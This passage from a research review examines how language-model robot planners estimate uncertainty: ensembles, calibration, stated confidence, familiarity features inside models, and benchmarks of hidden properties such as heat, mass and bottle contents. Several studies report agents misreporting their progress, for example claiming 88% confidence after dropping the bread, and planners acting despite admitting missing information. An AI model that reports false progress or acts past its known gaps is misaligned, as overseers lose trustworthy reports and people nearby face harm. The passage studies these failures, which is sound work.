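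Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) show in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that, in text prediction, an error shared by all members of an ensemble does not appear as disagreement. It is counted in the average entropy, which engineers usually attribute to chance. The researchers also measured how much disagreement is lost when models share part of their training. Models that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent ones, and the researchers' formula predicts a loss of about 82% for models that separate with a tenth of the training left. Fine-tuning several small add-ons to one pretrained model, a common way to build an ensemble with little compute, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

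That is a problem for robot developers, who usually start from one pretrained model. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that disagreement reveals a larger share of the missing knowledge as models grow, although the size of the effect depends on how much of the text they assume to be unpredictable in principle.

Other work questions whether disagreement measures missing knowledge. Members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training, according to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that, for a simple linear model with more parameters than data points, the variance between members equals the correct value multiplied by $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the spread of the random starting weights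 and $\tau$ is the spread of plausible weights before any data. Doubling $\alpha$ would therefore quadruple the reported uncertainty without changing what the models learned from the data. Planners are far from linear, so the result is more a reason for caution about the method than an estimate of its error in practice.

Models in an ensemble can also agree because they share a bias toward one answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that this bias can make them right or wrong together, just as a shared gap in knowledge would. GPT-3.5's bias toward D and E showed that KnowNo's multiple-choice format is vulnerable to this problem.

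The best evidence for comparing different models' answers comes from Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They tested five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarising. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, so the comparison caught confident errors that a single model's consistency had missed. For GPT-4o on a set of factual questions, adding cross-model disagreement raised the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one from 0.59 to 0.70.

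Measuring disagreement between models works best when a question has one right answer, because models that don't know it tend to give different wrong ones. A kitchen task often has several acceptable next steps, and with the hot pan the models can all choose the ordinary step, which is plausible but wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement can understate the uncertainty when models share similar pretraining data. Varying the prompt works even less well. Ren and colleagues tried 20 different prompts per decision as an alternative to KnowNo. This took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right option.

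### What post-training does to the probabilities

Most planners are pretrained models that developers have post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training worsens their calibration even when accuracy improves. One reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher on average by guessing.

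How much post-training harms calibration depends on the method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pretrained model and a version trained only to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. Post-training can also improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as a reward, and calibration improved on mathematics and multiple-choice tests without a loss of accuracy.

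Post-training may therefore explain why a planner gives a confidence of 0.99 where 0.91 would be right, but it doesn't explain the hot pan failure, because a perfectly calibrated planner fails there too.

### Confidence stated in words

A simpler approach is to ask the planner how confident it is. Many commercial models do not provide access to their token probabilities, so developers may have no alternative. Asking may also work better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the confidence post-trained models state in words is more accurate than their token probabilities.

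Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, tested this with agents in the video game Minecraft. When they asked GPT-4V for its confidence, the average gap between stated confidence and success was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had it work out a systematic plan first, the gap fell to 0.15. Two models fine-tuned for Minecraft had gaps of 0.49 and 0.43 when only asked for their confidence, and they did worse than GPT-4V with every prompt, perhaps because fine-tuning had damaged their general use of language. This matters for robots because their planners are often specialised in a similar way.

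Current models, like the older GPT-4V, are still overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it held. All eight models were generally more confident than accurate. In one case, an agent dropped the bread it was supposed to eat. The model took the empty hand as a sign that the agent had finished, and reported progress with 88% confidence even though the bread was visible on the floor.

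The stated numbers were still informative. Yang and colleagues measured how often a correct judgement received higher confidence than an incorrect one. The rate ranged from 53% to 93%, depending on the model and the kind of judgement, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence generally fell after an explicit error message and rose when the agent first saw an object that the task required. The rise is reasonable because finding the object is part of the task, but seeing a pan gives the agent little information about whether it is safe to touch.

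A simple correction, fitted separately for each model and kind of judgement, reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight models. But the correction preserves the order of the scores, so a hot pan and a cold pan that start with the same confidence also end with the same confidence. The test did not include heat, weight or fragility. The models' mistakes mostly concerned facts they could have checked in the image or accompanying text, so hidden physical states should be harder.

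A planner's stated confidence may also depend little on its reasoning about the case at hand. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning that precedes the confidence score in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. In roughly 64–73% of cases, the model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed. After training meant to improve calibration, the share rose to 70–79%. A planner like this could write that the pan may be hot and still report the same confidence it would have reported otherwise. For software agents more generally, Lin, Lan and colleagues found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

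Some planners write that they lack information and then act anyway. In one transcript from a 2023 study of whether vision-language models could supply physical facts to a robot, a user asked for the lightest piece of clothing on the floor. The planner, which had only a list of object names, wrote that it could not determine the weight of the objects but would bring one piece of clothing. It brought a hoodie, although a pair of socks lay nearby. The system had no mechanism to stop the robot when the planner wrote that information was missing.

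In another transcript, the user asked for all the containers the robot could "confidently determine" held water. The planner again had only names, and it wrote that it could not tell without more information and ended the task. It noted the missing information in both cases but stopped only in the second, perhaps because the instruction made confidence a condition. These are single examples from old models.

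Access to images did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers let the planner query two versions of a vision-language model about the containers and accept answers with a score above 0.8. The first version gave a probability of 0.98 that one bowl held water, and the second gave 0.96 that it did not. At least one version was wrong, even though both scores were far above the threshold.

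## Familiarity signals inside language models

A planner can miss a hot pan simply because its input doesn't include the temperature, but the argument is also that familiarity itself lowers the uncertainty score. The best evidence for such a mechanism comes from language models answering questions about people, films and cities. Researchers have found a signal inside these models that marks a name as familiar, and changing it can change whether the model answers or declines.

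### How researchers find the signal

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Single activations rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers train a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list. It turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $a(x)$ that is almost entirely zeros, and then reconstructs $x$ from that list. Training minimises

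$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_0,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $\|a(x)\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Researchers call an entry a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable kind of input.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to known or unknown names. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. The best features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

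Each feature has a direction $d$ in the space of activations. Steering strengthens a feature while the model runs by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations $x$, giving $x + \alpha d$. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and slightly less often than usual when they strengthened the known-name feature. In one example, it declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, then made up an answer once they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

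The features came from the pretrained version of Gemma, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining creates the signal and post-training connects it to refusals, which fits the argument that web pretraining causes the problem.

However, Ferrando and colleagues defined a known name as one the model could recall facts about, so their experiment can't separate familiarity from knowledge. They found other features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, so familiarity isn't the only signal available to a model.

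### When a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a name can register as familiar even when the model lacks the information to answer a question about it. Researchers traced which of the model's features strengthen or weaken others as it produces a word. They found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known people and topics suppress this group, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name Michael Batkin does not trigger this suppression, and the model replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

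The researchers also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the fact it needed.

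If the same mechanism applied to objects, a planner could recognise a wine glass but not detect that it lacks information about how hard to grip the glass.

The tracing covered only a few prompts in one model, and the changes to the features had to be large compared with their normal activity. Strengthening the unknown-name features was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

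### Recognising a name and getting the facts right

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness separately in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka recorded activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer.

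One of the measures, the inverse participation ratio, describes how concentrated the activity is. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The ratio is 1 if only one neuron is active and 0.001 if a thousand neurons are equally active. A related measure uses the entropy of the same shares $p_i$.

Brzezinka uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well such measures separate two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the groups' scores don't overlap. Pairing each of 42 famous names with each of 42 invented names gives 1,764 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 means that about 1,676 pairs are in the right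 order.

The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names at 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and model size. These scores are inflated because they come from each model's best layer. When Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and again picked the best layer, the 95th percentile was about 0.70 to 0.72, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5. Famous and obscure real athletes separated at 0.97 to 1.00, so the signal isn't only a reaction to made-up spellings. Obscure and invented athletes should have looked alike if the measures tracked familiarity alone, but they separated at 0.70 to 0.82, so spelling or plausibility must also contribute.

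The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model. But when marking required all five sampled answers to be correct, that model was right about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model was right about 19. More lenient marking raised the counts to 6 and 33.

Among the famous athletes, the two measures could not reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones. A trained classifier reached 0.93 in the largest model, but the group with wrong answers had only nine athletes, and results for the other models were inconsistent. In Brzezinka's example, the signal can show that the model has never encountered the invented athlete "Roman Lewandowicz", but not that it is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world title he never won.

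Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers seemed to detect wrong answers better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But that test also included the obscure and invented names, so part of the result may again reflect familiarity.

Brzezinka's second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), initially appears to contradict the first. It tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish names, from obscure to famous. On a subset of these names, a classifier trained to recognise familiarity predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 for the largest Bielik model. The AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.91, though that model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 names.

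The difference probably comes from the range of names. Models answer more accurately about famous people than obscure ones, so familiarity helps predict correctness across the whole range. It helps much less among famous people alone, because every name is familiar. Pans, bottles and wine glasses are all familiar too, like the famous names, so a familiarity signal that works well across all names could still be nearly useless in a kitchen.

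### Turning familiarity up and down

The second study also tested whether familiarity can control refusals. Brzezinka computed a "familiarity direction" in Gemma-4-12B by subtracting the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, then added or subtracted multiples of it at one layer while the model answered.

| Athletes | Refusal rate without steering | Direction of steering | Refusal rate with steering |
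|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | Less familiar | 1.00 |
| Obscure or invented | 0.73 | More familiar | 0.00 |

When steering removed the refusals, the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Steering with random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the text into nonsense. Even without steering, the famous athletes the model refused to describe tended to be those with the weakest familiarity signal.

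The experiment covered only one model and 42 athletes per group, and Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. The steering also continued throughout the answer. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so.

The other three model families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their activations also separated real names from invented ones. In the first study, Bielik declined only twice in 2,520 answers. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma often declined under the same instruction. It declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for cities.

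A model can therefore register that something is unfamiliar and still answer, unless its training has connected that signal to declining that kind of question. This creates a problem for robots that isn't part of the argument, because a planner might not stop even when a utensil is truly unfamiliar to it.

### Whether familiar objects resist new information

Suppose the planner does receive the missing fact, in a sentence such as "this pan just left the oven". It still has to give that sentence enough weight. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, developed a way to measure how much a piece of context changes a model's answers. For a question $q$, context $c$ and possible answers $a$, the context's persuasion score is

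$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities unchanged. A question's "susceptibility" is the average of this score over many contexts.

In an invented example, a planner gives "put the pan on the plastic tray" a probability of 0.91 and "let the pan cool first" 0.09. If the sentence about the oven changes these to 0.30 and 0.70, the sentence's persuasion score is 1.10. If it changes them only to 0.80 and 0.20, the score is 0.06. With the cut-off of 0.28 from the earlier stove example, the robot would ask for help in the first case and put the pan on the tray in the second.

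Du and colleagues compared real names with invented ones on 122 topics, such as a country's official language. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, context changed answers about real names significantly less than answers about invented ones on 73 topics with open-ended questions and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. Context also tended to change answers less when a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference between real and invented names generally grew with model size.

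If this carries over to objects, a planner might give too little weight to a warning about a pan because its training data contains so much text about pans. But Pythia is an old model with no post-training, and many of the contexts made false claims about encyclopedic facts, which gives some reason for a model's output not to follow them. The sentence about the oven does not contradict anything on the web, and training on text about pans could even make the warning more effective.

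In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues studied a related effect in 21 models. They presented made-up statements as true, then checked whether the models still accepted real facts. Statements about invented places and medicines generally disrupted this acceptance more than statements from well-known fiction did, and often made the models stop accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. The study varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, so it does not test whether a familiar object makes a model resist new information.

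### Seeing what is usually there

A similar effect occurs with images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models identified the subjects and counted their features perfectly in the unaltered pictures, but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers matched the usual fact, such as four legs for a dog. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that recognising the scene contributes to the error.

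Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, so poor counting can't be the main cause.

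Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the bias must start with recognition of the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been altered. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for the main test. Turning it on in four models raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

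These results matter when an image does contain a clue. A planner might miss steam above a pan or an oven glove beside it because the rest of the kitchen looks normal. The models missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number 64–67% of the time when something had been removed and 22–36% of the time when something had been added. The drain cleaner bottle is a similar case because its label is missing. But the altered pictures contained physically strange objects, while a hot pan or an unlabelled bottle is an ordinary sight.

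Vision-language models also carry some internal information about whether they recognise what is in an image. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), simple classifiers used four models' image representations to separate recognised from unrecognised subjects, with average scores of 83 to 85 out of 100. As with names, such a signal helps only if it affects what the model does, and a model's internal representations can reflect missing visual evidence even when its output doesn't mention it.

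### New facts and outdated self-judgment

Developers could respond by training planners on more facts about handling objects, but this may leave the model with an outdated estimate of what it can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this estimate a "feeling of knowing", a psychological term for a person's judgment that they could answer a question. According to the account they draw on, people infer this from whatever comes to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. Fu and colleagues use the term only for a measurable judgment and don't claim that language models work the same way.

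They ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly, and compute

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

They then test how well $J$ separates the questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the first group has a higher $J$ than one from the second.

Training on new facts raised accuracy in all seven models tested, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but in six it lowered the AUROC, which measures how well the questions a model can answer are distinguished from those it can't. Most of the declines were small (0.042 or less), and the two smallest models had been close to chance before training. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance.

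Some models more often erred by predicting that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right, while larger Qwen models tended to err by predicting that they could answer questions they got wrong. A robot making the first error would ask for help needlessly, and one making the second would continue when it should stop.

The damage was reversible. After teaching the models the new facts, Fu and colleagues trained them to judge their own answers. All seven then judged better than they had at the start and kept most of their gain in accuracy. This training had to be renewed as more facts were added. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 when the researchers left the self-judgment training unchanged after the first round, but stayed near 0.80 when they renewed it each time.

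Longer reasoning also made the models' judgments more extreme. As Qwen2.5-7B wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, $J$ moved towards 0 or 1. This result concerns how well $J$ predicted the model's own final "yes" or "no", so the model may have become more certain without becoming more accurate.

### From names to kitchen objects

Most of this evidence comes from factual questions, usually about named people and places, and the picture tests only required counting. None of the studies measured a planner's confidence about handling a common object, so applying their results to robots is an inference. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts.

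Planning also differs from answering quiz questions, so familiarity could affect a planner's option probabilities differently from how it affects refusals. In one of the 2023 robot transcripts described earlier, a planner ended its task because it could not tell which containers held water, even though containers are among the most familiar objects in a house. This is some evidence that the effect of familiarity in quizzes does not simply transfer to planning.

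No published study seems to have tested the link directly, but the experiment would not be difficult. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) already uses prompts that place a robot in an office kitchen and request its confidence in an action as a percentage. Researchers could give such a planner pairs of tasks that differ only in how familiar the object is, such as an ordinary frying pan and a rare cooking pot, both of unknown temperature. They would need to check that the planner knew both were used on a stove, since a difference in confidence could otherwise come from missing facts about the rarer one.

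If familiarity suppresses uncertainty, the planner should be more confident about the frying pan even though it lacks the same fact in both cases. Equal confidence would count against the argument's second premise, that the scores reflect familiarity. The planner could still be overconfident in both cases, but something other than familiarity would have to be the cause.

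## Heat, fragility and chemical contents: do models notice what a picture cannot show?

Several existing tests of vision-language models resemble the three household cases. They cover the temperature of water, the weight of kitchen tools, the fill level of an opaque bottle or the dangers on a laboratory bench. Others check whether a model declines to answer a question when a picture or video doesn't show enough to answer it.

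Most of these tests use images or video and involve no robot movement, so good scores are hard to generalize to robots. A question such as "What is the temperature of the water?" already mentions the property that matters, while an instruction to clear the stove does not. Poor scores generalize more easily, because a planner that misjudges a hidden property when asked about it is unlikely to do better when it isn't asked.

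### Heat

A picture of the oven pan doesn't directly show how hot the metal is, but it may contain cues, such as steam, an open oven or a glove beside the pan. *Position* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models rarely look for evidence that the question doesn't mention. Its benchmark includes 21 images in which the model must work out a temperature from signs such as steam, ice or condensation. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value or, on a looser standard, within 10%.

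The best models nearly match people on this task. By the looser standard, people, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were all right every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88% of the time. InternVL3-1B, a very small open model, was right 31% of the time. The commercial models date from late 2025, so current ones probably do at least as well.

Water is an easy case because its appearance reveals its temperature at two points. Water with melting ice in it is close to 0°C, and boiling water is close to 100°C. A model that recognises the ice or the bubbles can give the temperature from text it was trained on. A dry pan looks about the same at 20°C and 200°C.

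A cue can also make the pans that lack it look safer. Suppose one pan in ten is hot, as before, half of hot pans give off visible steam, and steam appears near 2% of cold pans for some other reason. Steam then raises the probability that a pan is hot from 10% to about 74%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 5%. A planner that used steam correctly would catch half of the hot pans but become more confident that the other half were cold.

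The model also has to notice the clue. Huang and colleagues gave six models ten cluttered images, with many objects but few useful clues, and asked them to write out their reasoning. The questions covered heat and other properties. Gemini 3 Pro solved half of them, and the average across models was 17%. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model's description never mentioned the relevant clue. Ten images are too few for a reliable rate, but a real kitchen looks more like these images than like a picture of a single glass of iced water.

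The researchers then named the relevant object in the prompt, and later its relevant attributes. Medium-sized models improved, but larger ones stayed the same or got worse. This is evidence against the simplest remedy, a standing instruction to look for steam and oven gloves, but the test again used only ten images.

The benchmark can't show whether a model would have called a picture inconclusive if allowed to. Its instructions forbid ranges and words such as "maybe", so every model had to give one temperature, however weak the evidence.

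### Fragility and grip

A robot lifting a wine glass has to stay between two limits, the force below which the glass slips and the force above which it cracks. *Exp-Force* (2026) describes the lower limit with a standard friction model, in which the weight of the object equals the grasp force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. Rearranged, this gives

$$F_{\min} = \frac{mg}{\mu},$$

where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between the object and the gripper. For an invented glass of 150 g with $\mu = 0.5$, the minimum force is 2.9 newtons. If the bowl is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 newtons. The upper limit depends on the thickness of the glass and on flaws such as hairline cracks, which a photograph may not show.

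Models now estimate mass fairly well. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, filmed about 300 everyday objects from all sides with a phone that also measures distance with a laser. They weighed nearly all of the objects and had models estimate the mass from the video. If $m$ is the true mass and $\hat m$ the estimate, the score is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{m}{\hat m}, \frac{\hat m}{m}\right).$$

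A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of double or half the true mass scores 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778 from the plain images. For the 150 g glass, that score would correspond to an estimate of about 117 g or 193 g, and the calculated minimum force would be 2.3 or 3.8 newtons instead of 2.9. The robot would make a much larger error by treating the wet glass as dry.

Yokomizo and colleagues let the model request a box drawn around the object, lines marking its height and width, or a computer-generated picture of its cross-section. Each of these visual aids raised the average score a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with the box, at 0.806. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with the height and width lines, which raised its score from 0.721 to 0.754.

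The measured lengths can be badly wrong for glass objects, because the laser may pass through the glass and make the phone overestimate the distance. In a simple camera model, an object's estimated length is proportional to its estimated distance, so a distance that is 30% too large makes the length 30% too large. A model that scaled all three dimensions this way would overestimate the volume by a factor of about 2.2. The robot would then grip a light, fragile object as if it were heavy.

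An image-editing model draws the cross-sections from a view of the object's outside, so they add only a guess about the inside. Yokomizo and colleagues found that some cross-sections included parts that did not exist, which could make the mass estimate too high. A cross-section of an opaque bottle could likewise show a plausible liquid that isn't there.

Yokomizo and colleagues filmed an object, estimated its mass and used the estimate to set the current in a robot arm's gripper. Their estimate led to a stable grasp, while one from an earlier method, which reconstructs the object's shape in three dimensions, led to a grip too weak to lift it. This demonstration shows that mass estimates can be useful before contact, but it doesn't test how often a robot would break something.

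*Exp-Force* measures the smallest grip force that will hold an object. Its gripper starts at 0.25 newtons and slowly lifts the object by 5 cm, tightening slightly whenever a sensor detects slipping. The objects included fragile ones both below and above 100 g. Vision-language models that had to choose a force without any examples consistently overestimated this minimum. An overestimate only wastes effort on a tin can, but it brings the grip on a wine glass closer to the force that would crack it. The procedure measures only the minimum, so it doesn't show how many of these estimates would have broken the object.

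Some systems estimate how to grip an object from a picture alone. *PhysVGGT* (2026) predicts friction, hardness, stiffness and mass from one image, then combines friction and mass into a map of the force needed to hold the object at each point. In one example, the map marks an object's rubbery top as the place to hold and shows that gripping its slick legs would take more than 250 newtons. Such a map could steer a robot away from an obviously slippery surface, but a thin film of water or grease could make it wrong.

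### The contents of a bottle

In the drain cleaner case, a picture may show neither what the liquid is nor how much there is. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the amount of liquid and other properties that a camera can't see. Five people handled everyday objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a pressure-sensing glove. Models then compared pairs of clips, for example to decide which bottle held more liquid.

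The researchers separated hard questions from unanswerable ones by filming some clips in which the property was visible, such as the fill level of a transparent bottle, and others in which it was hidden, as with an opaque bottle. The question and answer options were the same for both.

Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 66.4% when the property was visible and 49.8% when it was hidden, where guessing would score 50%. The gap was larger when Zeng and colleagues counted only the tasks that came in both versions, with averages of 66.4% and 45.9%. Claude Opus 5, a recent and capable model tested in October 2026, did no better on hidden properties, scoring 48.7%.

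No method could do much better from the video alone, because the video didn't contain the needed information. But three of the four models favored the second clip, picking it in 71% to 82% of the comparisons with a hidden property, although the first clip was right about half the time. When Zeng and colleagues swapped the order of the clips, the models chose the same clip again in only 32% to 49% of pairs. A robot using such a comparison to decide which bottle to carry upright would be choosing mostly by the order of its images.

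After training on clips from the other participants, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 67.4% on hidden properties using video alone. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it learned to use indirect visual signs, for example judging how many elastic bands were in a stretched bundle by its thickness. Such signs can be useful, but they are least reliable in the cases that matter for safety. For example, a bottle's shape usually indicates what it contains, but it would mislead a model if someone had poured drain cleaner into an old lemonade bottle.

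Zeng and colleagues offered only two answers to each comparison, so the models had no way to decline to answer. The comparisons were also about how much liquid there was, not which liquid it was.

Tests with laboratory chemicals give better evidence of whether models recognise what a substance can do. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras to photograph 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The scenes include hazard symbols and transparent glassware. Models had to identify what was unsafe, explain what could go wrong, and plan the robot's next steps. In the more dangerous scenes, the robot had to stop and warn someone or refuse the task.

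The models did much better when they could choose from a list than when they had to write their own answers.

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Safety score for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% |

A multiple-choice question can name the hazard among its options, so the model only has to confirm it, whereas a planner in a kitchen has to notice the hazard without a hint. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap between rating a property when asked and mentioning it unprompted, but here the gap appears with images from a robot's own cameras.

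GPT-5.2 named about 70% of the unsafe factors that annotators had marked, but only 42% of the factors it named were among those marked. For people, the figures were 85% and 90%. A robot that stopped for every factor GPT-5.2 listed would therefore stop for many things that the annotators thought harmless.

None of these models controlled the robot, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The scenes are also easier than the household case in one respect, because they include a hazard symbol. Even perfect symbol reading would not help a planner with the unlabelled bottle.

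### An uncertainty estimate that shrinks with every photograph

A planner might still be safe if it attached an honest uncertainty to its guesses. Chopra, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGS*, built a system that tries to do this for properties such as friction and hardness. It photographs an object from many angles, divides it into parts, and asks GPT-5 for the material of each part, the value of the property and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then combines the answers into a single estimate with a variance:

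$$\text{Var}[\psi] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\kappa}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the property, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the expected variation within a material, and $\kappa$ measures how much evidence has accumulated. More confident answers increase $\kappa$, which reduces the epistemic part.

The estimates improved on earlier methods, with errors up to 61% lower for hardness and 18% lower for friction. But the uncertainty formula counts repeated guesses as new evidence. If $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 0.04 and $\kappa$ rises from 1 to 10 as more photographs come in, the epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.04 to 0.004, even though ten photographs of one glass are not ten tests of its friction. If GPT-5 makes the same guess from every side because the glass looks like any other, the robot would report low epistemic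 uncertainty about a surface it had never touched, as the argument predicts.

The error comes from the statistical assumption that each view supplies independent evidence, not from the web training itself. A designer could correct it by setting a minimum uncertainty that photographs cannot reduce further. But familiarity would make the error worse, since a familiar object is more likely to get the same confident label from every angle.

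### Recognising that a property is indeterminate

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the missing judgement more directly by asking models 180 multiple-choice questions about physical uncertainty in videos, with "Indeterminate (not enough evidence)" among the options. Some questions concern a physical parameter, such as whether the coefficient of friction between a hoop and clothing is less than 0.3, which nobody could settle by watching. Others concern an outcome, such as whether a man on a ladder will move up and down. The paper reports one score for both kinds together.

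| Model | Correct on uncertainty questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% |
| Grok 4 | 71.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5, five versions | 36.7–41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, three versions | 34.4–56.7% |

Guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, beat Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-6 Sol answered 108 of the 180 questions correctly, while the older GPT-5.2 answered 137. Weaker vision can't easily explain that drop, because GPT-6 Sol scored 74% on recognising how the camera moved, compared with 38.5% for GPT-5.2.

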